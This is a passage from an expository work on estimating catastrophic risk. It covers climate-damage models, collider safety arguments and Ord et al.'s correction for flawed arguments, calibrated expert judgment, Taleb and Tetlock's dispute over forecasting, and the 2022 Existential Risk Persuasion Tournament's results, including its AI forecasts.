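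People can use such exercises to identify exactly what they disagree about, which they can't do with Pindyck's survey if an expert just answers "10%". But the exercises don't establish which curve is right. The Intercept reports that Nicholas Stern himself later joined Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor in calling models of this kind inadequate for extreme risk, partly because nobody can claim to know the probabilities. Weitzman took a middle position. He wanted economists to keep doing the calculations with many curves, to respect any conclusion that held up across them, and to admit to politicians when none did.

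### Higher estimates, and one retraction

Several later studies have raised the damage estimates. Howard and Sterner (2017), in *Few and not so far between*, removed duplicates from the collection of damage studies and corrected for differences in method. Putting their preferred curve into the 2013 version of DICE raised the social cost of carbon three- to fourfold. The effect of their corrections depended greatly on how they treated speculative estimates for warming above 4°C. The economist Richard Tol says that they misread some papers, counted some estimates twice and included others that are not estimates.

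Newer work relies more on observation. Economists compare how output changed in hot and cool years, or wet and dry ones, in the same place. To forecast from these records, they must also decide how long the harm lasts. The economy recovers if a hot year lowers output only for that year, but the loss accumulates if higher temperatures lower growth. Cutting annual growth from 2% to 1.8% for 80 years leaves output almost 15% lower than it would have been. Tol argues that a change in temperature might affect growth, but that a permanently higher temperature should not keep reducing it for ever.

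*The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, *Nature*, 2024), the most widely reported of these studies, used about 40 years of data on more than 1,600 regions to project that climate change would make world income 19% lower by mid-century than it would otherwise have been. In 2025 other researchers found that faulty data for one country, Uzbekistan, had strongly affected the results. Leaving Uzbekistan out reduced the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. *Nature* retracted the paper that December. Kotz and colleagues' corrected analysis put the mid-century loss at 17%, with a wider error band.

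A loss of 23% is still several times the loss the 2008 DICE curve gives for 4 or 5°C of warming. But the episode shows that a large number of observations does not guarantee a reliable forecast. The study had tens of thousands of observations, and an error in a small fraction of them changed its end-of-century forecast by more than half, because the method extended short-lived effects in the data decades into the future.

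Nordhaus has raised his own figures too. In the latest version of DICE, which Barrage and Nordhaus describe in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, the optimal policy allows much less warming than before and the social cost of carbon is much higher. They changed the carbon cycle, the climate module and the discount rate as well as the damages, so the increase doesn't come only from new evidence of harm. In the published model, 3°C of warming reduces output by 3.1%. About 1.6 percentage points come from an updated survey of damage studies and 1 point from a study of tipping points, such as the thawing of permafrost. Barrage and Nordhaus added the remaining half a point by judgement, to allow for everything the studies leave out.

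## Particle colliders and the chance that the safety argument is wrong

For particle colliders, an allowance like Barrage and Nordhaus's half a percentage point can be a thousand times larger than the estimate it corrects. A collider drives two beams of particles into each other at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that such a collision could destroy the Earth, first at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island, which started up in 2000, and then at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, which started up in 2008. Physicists answered that the risk was tiny or zero. In response, *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that such an estimate holds only if the safety argument behind it is sound.

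Probability estimates for this kind of disaster go back to the first atomic bomb. Kent (2003) recounts in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the physicist Arthur Compton would reportedly have stopped the bomb test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere or oceans had exceeded three in a million, and that he said the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found no such probability in the wartime analysis, which argued from physical principles that the fire could not spread. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head".

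### Three imagined disasters

Before RHIC started running, a committee of four physicists examined three fears. One was that empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state. A violent collision might then start a bubble of lower energy that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Another was that a collision could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

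The committee gave most attention to strangelets. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would be a small lump of matter that also contains many strange quarks, which are heavier. If it had a negative charge, it would attract positively charged nuclei, absorb them and grow. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe the end result as a ball with the Earth's mass and a radius of about 100 metres.

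The physicists Glashow and Wilson, quoted in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), list what would have to be true for strangelets made at RHIC to cause a disaster. Strangelets would have to exist, which is conceivable, and form fairly stable lumps, which is unlikely. They would need a negative charge, although theory strongly favours a positive one, and RHIC would have to be able to make them, which is exceedingly unlikely. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the committee's report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, treats such theoretical reasons as sufficient. Glashow and Wilson thought that repeating the word "unlikely" was not enough when the whole planet was at stake, so physicists also looked for evidence that similar collisions had already happened in nature.

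### What the Moon and the stars can rule out

Cosmic rays are particles and nuclei from space, some of them far more energetic than anything a collider produces. By one count, about 10⁴⁷ collisions like RHIC's have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, while RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. If natural collisions had ever destabilised empty space, nobody would be here, so Jaffe and colleagues put the chance that RHIC would do so below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already caused about 100,000 times as many comparable collisions as the LHC's planned programme would.

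The comparison with cosmic rays is weaker for strangelets, because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target. Any strangelet produced would move at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up when it hit another nucleus. In a collider the beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge slowly enough to survive. Cosmic rays have caused some 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon, but the Moon's survival is only weak evidence that colliders are safe if any strangelets produced there broke up because they were moving too fast.

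Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars, and a star that contained one would eventually explode like a supernova. If each collision at RHIC's energy has a probability *p* of making a dangerous strangelet, the chance that a star like the Sun contains one is about 10¹⁶*p*. Astronomers see about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. They would have noticed if strangelets raised that rate by more than half, so *p* must be below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, which gives an annual risk of at most one in 500 million.

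This bound also has a gap. Jaffe and colleagues explain that a strangelet might decay long before reaching a star, yet last long enough to be dangerous in a laboratory. Their own bounds on the risk, based on the Moon's survival, ranged from two in 100 billion to one in 100,000 for ten years of running the collider, depending on their assumptions about strangelets.

### When is a bound low enough?

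Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this was wrong, because at the highest risk their bound allows, the expected number of disasters in that time is one, and the Earth would have only a 37% chance of surviving. The first version of the committee's report had made a similar mistake, calling bounds as weak as one in 10,000 a comfortable margin of error. The committee withdrew the remark after Kent objected.

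Kent then multiplied the bounds by the world's population, about six billion at the time. Dar and colleagues' ten-year bound of one in 50 million gives a maximum of 120 expected deaths, and the committee's weakest bound gives a maximum of 60,000. He doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd", according to a *New Scientist* report that Kent cites.

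Kent stressed that these are upper bounds and that the true risk may well be zero. He asked whether the bound alone was low enough to justify going ahead, and did not dispute the estimate or its error band. British rules on radioactive waste did not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. By analogy, Kent suggested that the risk of killing everyone should be well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, a limit that none of the published strangelet bounds came close to meeting.

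In a 2015 note he added that the Moon's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. If the risk were as high as the committee's bounds allow, the Moon would have met one dangerous strangelet on average, but would still have had a 37% chance of meeting none. At the 95% confidence used earlier for the reactor record, the bounds would allow three times as much risk.

### Evidence that only survivors can collect

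*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) explains why the Earth's survival is especially poor evidence that such disasters are rare. Even if disasters sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the few observers left would all look back on a long past without one. The survival of other objects avoids this bias if people could have lived to see those objects destroyed. The other planets in the solar system have lasted 4.6 billion years, and many stars are older.

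This doesn't work for the decay of empty space, because the bubble would arrive at the same moment as the light that revealed it. Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth instead. If such bubbles were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a bubble reached their region. The Earth formed fairly late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that disasters of this kind strike a given place at most once in a billion years. Assuming that nature triggers them at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do, they put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year.

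In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that the argument contained a fundamental error. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate, early and late planets have the same chance of surviving their first five billion years, so we can't infer the rate from when the Earth formed. The argument works only if a disaster can also prevent planets from forming later. An asteroid can't do that, and a black hole or strangelet probably wouldn't stay close enough. A bubble of decayed space presumably could, and that was the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument. Kent's other objection affects their final figure more. On the committee's most cautious assumptions, the natural rate exceeds the collider rate by a factor of ten, not 1,000, which would raise their upper limit on the risk to 10⁻¹⁰.

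### Black holes and the changing case for the LHC

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the arguments about black holes changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might make them if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at short distances. A CERN group answered in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that nearly all physicists accept but nobody has observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it.

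CERN then commissioned more work. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, still expected black holes made in collisions to evaporate, but asked what would happen if they did not. Most would carry an electric charge. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, and both have survived. For neutral ones, the danger depends on the distance below which gravity becomes unusually strong.

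- If this distance is less than about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies.
- If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old.

Every possible distance falls in at least one of these ranges, and anything between 15 and 200 ångströms falls in both.

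Johnson thinks the sequence of confident conclusions and replacement arguments could be a sign of research aimed at a result chosen in advance. He quotes John Ellis, who led the 2008 review, as calling such reviews "a foregone conclusion". The same sequence would appear if the conclusion was right from the start and people gradually found better reasons for it. Either way, physicists twice in ten years had to replace an argument they had offered as sufficient.

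CERN, which was defending the collider's safety, never published a probability of disaster. Johnson reports that CERN's chief scientific officer told a journalist that staff had instructions to call the probability zero, not very small.

### The correction for a flawed argument

Ord and colleagues start from the fact that an argument is either sound or unsound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability of disaster has two parts:

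P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

A safety report can supply only P(X|A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. The report's own calculation contributes only about a thousandth of the total. If the physicists improved their result from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the corrected risk would fall by 0.1%.

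The two new inputs matter far more, as the table shows for the same report.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
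| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

If each input could be ten times higher or lower, the corrected risk could range from one in 100 million to one in 10,000.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for most risks, doubt about an argument is not evidence of danger, since the true risk might be lower than the report's figure. But when the reported risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. The formula would not have helped the reviewers of the reactor study, who could not say whether the study's estimate was too high or too low. With the same two inputs, the formula raises the study's risk of one in 20,000 by about 2%.

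Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way it could, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous. They also calculate that even if there were a 90% chance that their own method was wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the weighted average of the two figures would be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

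### What error rates can support

The formula follows from the rules of probability, so the dispute is about its inputs. There are some data on the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers that found a retraction rate of about six in 100,000 and estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. The 11% counts individual results, although Johnson writes that one in ten articles was flawed.

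None of these rates comes from particle physics, and Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the hard sciences may be less prone to error. But longer arguments are riskier, and Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' paper. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one. A mistake may also lie in the model or the underlying theory. In 1954 the designers of the American bomb test Castle Bravo expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

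The collider papers' own record of errors is more relevant, and it is poor. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports that Kent, a Cambridge physicist, found serious errors in both safety papers of 1999 that understated the risk. Kent then mistakenly doubled one of the committee's bounds when he copied it, and the error stood in his published article until 2015, when Johnson queried the figure. In this small literature, the chance that a paper contains some error is clearly much higher than one in 1,000.

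But none of the known errors revealed a way for a collider to destroy the Earth, which makes the error rates hard to use. Suppose one argument in ten contains an error, but only one in 1,000 contains an error that ruins its conclusion, and a ruined conclusion leaves a one in 1,000 chance of disaster. The corrected risk is then one in a million. Multiplying that chance of disaster by the one in ten rate for all errors gives one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high because most of those errors are harmless. The more kinds of mistake we count as errors, the lower the chance of disaster given an error has to be.

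No data support that second input, and Ord and colleagues say that we have very little idea what value to give it. A physicist might reasonably argue that it must be tiny, because a dangerous black hole would still need extra dimensions of the right size and a failure of evaporation. But that argument relies on some of the same physics that we are supposing might be wrong. The corrected figure is therefore a second judgement. The formula does show that nobody should quote a risk far below the chance that the argument for it is wrong, unless they also have a reason to think that disaster would be very unlikely even in that case.

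### A second argument

A second safety argument can sharply reduce the risk. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster when both are flawed is one in 1,000, the flaws add one in a billion to the risk. But two arguments can share a mistake, just as one flood can stop two reactor pumps. If a shared mistake accounts for a tenth of each argument's chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed rises to about one in 10,000, and the flaws add about one in 10 million to the risk.

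Kent raised the concern that the safety argument for RHIC could itself be wrong. The bounds from the Moon and stars rely on assumptions about how strangelets form and move, so if those assumptions are wrong, the bounds may be wrong too. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's paper because each of its arguments applies if the previous one fails. The failure of one argument can even strengthen another. A black hole loses its charge by a process that rests on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. If those principles fail and black holes don't evaporate, they probably keep their charge as well, which makes the argument about charged black holes more reliable in the case where it is needed.

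People can share mistakes as well as theories. Mangano also worked on CERN's safety review, and four of its five authors belonged to CERN's own theory division. Johnson adds that about half the world's particle physicists use CERN, so disinterested experts are hard to find. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent suggested that one group should argue for safety while another looks for flaws in the argument. Ord and colleagues recommend doing this and repeating the calculations independently.

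"Probing the Improbable" gives an illustration in which society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. Even if the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to meet that limit. The paper calls this too bold to assume without further argument. It does not conclude that the LHC was dangerous, but it does conclude that the safety report should not be the final word, and it asks for a group with expertise beyond physics to study the missing inputs. It also predicts that CERN would go ahead without such a study, which CERN did.

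### What safe running can show

Some 25 years of collisions at RHIC and later the LHC have done no harm. If the annual risk is constant, this record rules out, at 95% confidence, only a risk above about 12% a year. It favours an annual risk of one in a billion over one in a million by a ratio of just 1.000025 to one. For a sudden disaster, even this evidence is debatable, because nobody would survive to record one. That problem makes almost no difference here, since 25 safe years would be negligible evidence anyway. It matters much more for arguments from the Earth's billions of years of survival, and it is a good reason to prefer arguments from white dwarfs, whose explosions people could have seen.

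A clean record is even weaker evidence against a slow disaster. According to Johnson, a stable black hole might take 300,000 years to consume the Earth in the fastest case that Giddings and Mangano considered. If the LHC had made one in its first year, people might not have noticed it yet.

The collision results are better evidence than the years without a disaster, because they test the assumptions behind the safety arguments. RHIC's results fitted a simple model in which particles emerge as if from a furnace at more than a trillion degrees. Ellis and colleagues compare the chance of making a strangelet there to the chance of making an ice cube in a furnace. RHIC also collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to the iron nuclei in cosmic rays and on the Moon, and the speeds of the particles produced supported the committee's assumptions. At the LHC, physicists have searched for microscopic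 black holes and found none. Kent had suggested a cautious first round of experiments to check the physics before RHIC ran in full. RHIC's data came too late for the decision to start RHIC, but in time for the review of the LHC.

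## Expert forecasts of global catastrophe

Physicists could test some of the assumptions behind their safety arguments by running a collider. But no established theory gives the chance that a nuclear war, a pandemic or an artificial intelligence (AI) system will kill a tenth of humanity this century. Anyone who wants a figure has to ask people for one, as RMS did about hurricanes in 2005 and 2008 and Pindyck did about climate damage. The figure is only as good as those people's ability to quantify their own uncertainty. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, has been measuring this ability since the 1980s.

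### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

In Cooke's method, each expert answers the questions of interest, which nobody can check yet, and about ten test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert usually estimates the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The true value should fall between the lowest and highest estimates nine times in ten.

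Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, explains how to turn the answers into weights.

1. The analyst counts how often the truth fell into each of the four intervals that the three values mark out. For *N* questions, with *sᵢ* the observed share in an interval and *pᵢ* the expected share (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%), the analyst calculates 2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*). The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by bad luck. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.
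2. The information score rewards narrow bands. Halving the width of every band roughly doubles it.
3. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but it is zero if the accuracy score is below a cut-off, often 0.05.

Suppose Anna's bands contain the truth on nine questions out of ten. If the truth falls below her band once, in its lower half four times and in its upper half five times, her accuracy score is 0.68. Ben's bands are half as wide but contain the truth only five times. If the truth falls below his band twice, in its lower half three times, in its upper half twice and above it three times, his accuracy score is 0.014. His information score is about twice Anna's, so without a cut-off she would get about 24 times his weight. With an accuracy cut-off of 0.05, he gets no weight. Analysts often choose the cut-off that gives the whole panel the best score, which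 typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 such studies, on subjects from Icelandic eruptions to Asian carp in Lake Erie. Most of the 516 experts did badly, with 383 receiving a calibration score below 0.05. If all of them had been well calibrated, about 26 would have scored that low by chance. Lewis's group had criticised the reactor study's error bands on the same grounds, but had no known answers to check them against.

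### Are the differences only noise?

Weighting experts by their scores makes sense only if the scores reflect lasting differences between them. An expert may score well because she had a good day or because the questions happened to suit her. Cooke and his co-authors use the term "random expert hypothesis" for the idea that all such differences in scores are luck. Anyone who weights experts equally without looking at their records is in effect relying on this hypothesis.

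To test whether the differences between experts are noise, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel. For a panel of 15, they created 15 made-up experts by randomly dealing out the real experts' answers to each question, using every answer once. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels. If the differences are noise, the real panel should look like one of the shuffled ones, and its average accuracy should be above the shuffled median in about half of the panels.

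The panel's actual average score was above the median of the shuffled averages in 42 of the 49 panels. It was above the 95th percentile in 20 panels, compared with the two or three expected by chance. If only noise were at work, the probability of a result this extreme across all the panels would be about three in a trillion. Shuffling lowers a panel's average because it spreads the worst experts' misses over everyone, and a few bad misses can ruin a score. Cooke later extended the test to 58 studies and got almost the same result.

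Noise may still explain some of the panels. The 2019 paper estimates that it would be wrong to reject the hypothesis in about 22% of them, but this makes the common mistake of treating each panel's *p*-value as the probability that the hypothesis is true there. A rougher but safer estimate uses the seven panels that were at or below the median. A panel affected only by noise should fall in this group half the time, so seven results there suggest that there may be up to about 14 such panels.

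The test also doesn't show why experts differ. A cautious person who always gives very wide bands would score well on accuracy without knowing much about volcanoes. The information score is meant to stop such a person from getting a large weight.

### What performance weights gain and lose

Cooke and colleagues separately checked whether the weights improve forecasts. They calculated weights from 80% of the test questions in each study and used the rest to compare the weighted panel with one that counted everybody equally. The weighted panel had the better combined score in 42 of the 49 studies because its bands were narrower, but its average accuracy score was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54.

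*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a study of foodborne disease with 112 overlapping panels, found the same trade-off. In a related paper, *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, the weighted panels had the better combined score in 62% of cases. A narrower band helps when a health ministry must divide a budget between diseases. The trade-off is less attractive for a rare disaster, because the main danger is that the truth lies outside the band.

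The weights for a particular panel can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and his co-authors recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions the calculation left out. Cooke and his co-authors accept that such tests support the method in general but not the weights in any one study.

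Critics of performance weights, led by Bolger and Rowe, argue that lasting differences between experts are too hard to measure. They also want evidence from the questions experts were hired to answer, not only from test questions. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report these objections in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* and offer some evidence from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. Participants gave probabilities for events such as Turkey's release of the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a certain date. From the third year, the organisers of one team grouped the previous year's best forecasters together without telling them. That group beat the others, though not by a statistically significant margin. Applying Cooke's weights within the group improved its forecasts slightly further, but this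 gain was also not significant and was measured on the same questions used to calculate the weights.

The results point in the same direction as Cooke's but are much weaker. Without test questions, people tend to choose experts by reputation. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on a set of questions. The experts largely agreed on who would do well, but their rankings predicted actual performance poorly.

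### Averaging best guesses

Many surveys ask only for a best guess and then average the answers. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) argues that nobody should do this with experts. The errors in their best guesses have very fat tails, so a few guesses are wrong by enormous factors. The average error may never converge as more experts are added, because a larger panel is more likely to include someone who is wildly wrong. If nine people guess 2 and a tenth guesses 10,000, the average is about 1,000.

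*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke 2025) covers 40 panels with 698 experts and 10,189 forecasts. Cooke divided the size of each error by the true value, so a guess of 30 when the truth is 10 has an error of 2. Averaging the experts' guesses gave a mean error of about 23,000, compared with 6.3 for the guesses of each panel's most accurate expert. In an earlier set of 49 panels, averaging best guesses gave a mean error of about 1,470. Combining the experts' whole distributions and taking the median reduced it to 3.8 with equal weights and 2.2 with performance weights.

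These figures exaggerate the difference because the measure can penalise high guesses far more than low ones. A guess can be too high by any factor, but a guess of zero always has an error of exactly 1, so answering zero to every question would have beaten all of these methods. A fairer comparison in the 2019 paper uses ratios, which a single huge miss can't dominate in the same way. In a typical case, the average of the best guesses was about 1.3 times as far from the truth as the middle of the equally weighted distribution, and about 1.6 times as far as the middle of the performance-weighted one. Cooke's advice still holds on this measure, but the benefit is much smaller.

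The advice is harder to apply to a single yes-or-no event. Someone who says that a disaster has a 1% chance has already given a whole distribution, since the only other outcome is no disaster. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, which limits the error in percentage points, but forecasts of rare events can still differ by enormous factors. Suppose nine people say one in a million and a tenth person says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100 and the median is one in a million. Cooke's method with equal weights would give the mean, while the best-known survey of global catastrophes reports medians. Rasmussen's team faced this problem with the control rods, where the choice of average changed the answer 500-fold.

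### The probability of a disaster and its size

Nassim Taleb has a different objection to such forecasts. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) argues that skill at forecasting whether a loss will cross a threshold gives no information about how far beyond it the loss will go. The paper was a reply to the psychologist Philip Tetlock and two colleagues, who had written that Taleb set up a false choice between yes-or-no probabilities and full distributions, and that tournament forecasts can help to flag tail risk. Tetlock led the Good Judgment Project, which won the intelligence agency's tournament and became known for its "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions. He and Taleb had written a paper together in 2013 on the difference between yes-or-no forecasts and real exposure to risk, but by 2022 they disagreed about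 what it had said.

Their argument rests on an identity. Let *P*(*x*) be the chance that a loss exceeds *x*. The expected loss from events above a threshold *K* is then

*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* upwards.

The first term is the probability multiplied by the smallest loss that counts. The second term covers any loss beyond that minimum, and it can be far larger than the first if the distribution has a fat tail. Suppose two kinds of disaster each have a 1% chance a year of killing more than a million people. Deaths follow a power law in both, with an exponent of 2 for one and 0.5 for the other, and neither can kill more than the world's eight billion people.

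| | Exponent 2 | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of more than 1 million deaths | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| More than 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 316 |
| More than 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected deaths a year from events above 1 million | 20,000 | 1.8 million |

A forecaster who got the 1% right could still be wrong about the expected deaths by a factor of 90. Expected deaths can even rise when the probability falls. If the chance of passing a million deaths halved while the exponent fell from 2 to 0.5, the expected deaths would rise from 20,000 a year to about 900,000. Taleb and his co-authors put the exponent for pandemics and wars well below 1, so they consider the right-hand column the realistic one.

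Quantitative risk models also show that small errors in a probability can become large errors in the estimated death toll. With a tail exponent of 0.5, doubling all the probabilities in the tail quadruples the death toll that has a one in 1,000 chance each year, from 100 million to 400 million. With an exponent of 2, the toll rises by only 41%.

Tetlock's best answer, however, comes from the same identity, whose second term consists entirely of probabilities of crossing higher thresholds. Someone who knew the chance of exceeding 1 million, 10 million and 100 million deaths could tell the two columns apart. A series of yes-or-no forecasts can therefore describe the whole tail, although a single one is a poor guide to the expected loss. But forecasters earn their reputation on common events, and nobody can check their figures for the thresholds that matter most. Tetlock has conceded much of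 this. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes tournaments as badly suited to such risks, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-range questions that stand in for distant outcomes are hard to find.

The objection is also weaker when the size of the loss is fixed. If the question is whether humanity will die out, there is no larger loss beyond the threshold, so the probability covers nearly everything a forecaster could say about the loss.

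Tetlock's side challenged Taleb to publish the results of the strategies he uses to profit from market crashes. Taleb and colleagues answered that one trading record proves nothing about a mathematical claim, that qualified investors could already see the returns, and that "the burden is on forecasters to forecast". They are right that Taleb's profits have no bearing on that claim. They also ask what practical difference it makes to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. This matters only if someone's decision depends on a threshold between the two, but the same is true of refining any estimate, including one of the expected loss.

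### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of the 169 participants were superforecasters and others were specialists in nuclear war, disease, AI or other relevant fields. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, a few about the year 2100 and many about the next few years, and then explained their reasons to one another. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

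A catastrophe meant an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people were left. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that perhaps nothing in recorded history would count as a catastrophe by this definition. The Black Death and Genghis Khan's wars each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over several decades. Forecasters therefore had no past cases to count for any of the threats.

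According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that AI specialists gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The superforecasters gave 2.1% and 0.38%.

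The superforecasters' figures for three causes show how a second threshold helps with Taleb's problem.

| Superforecasters' median, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | below 0.1% |
| Natural or engineered disease | 1.8% | about 0.01% |
| AI | 2.1% | 0.38% |

The forecasters thought disease and AI about equally likely to kill a tenth of humanity, but considered extinction dozens of times more likely from AI. On these figures, roughly one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with fewer than one in 100 of those caused by disease. They thought nuclear war was the most likely of the three to cause a catastrophe, but that it would seldom cause extinction. Someone deciding whether to spend money on vaccines, arms control or AI safety would therefore rank the three differently depending on whether they cared more about preventing catastrophe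 or extinction. The ranking still rests on opinion, but the forecasters have at least given their opinion of how likely the most extreme outcomes are.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, superforecasters and specialists had not materially changed each other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The outcome may not settle the disagreement either, because the absence of a catastrophe by 2100 would favour the superforecasters' 9% over the specialists' 20% by only 1.14 to one.

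### What the short-range questions showed

The organisers hoped that the questions due to be settled sooner would show which forecasters to trust. By 2025, 38 of the 172 had been settled, on subjects including nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public.

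Individual forecasters, whether specialists or superforecasters, failed to beat two simple baselines, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much better than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend. The baselines did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. They are still useless as guides to catastrophe. The no-change rule, for example, gives nuclear war no chance at all, yet it would score well on that question for as long as no war occurred.

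Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Specialists gave a probability of 8.6% to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. AI systems also did better than either group expected on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters were again less accurate. The superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, the specialists' was $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and specialists 600,000.

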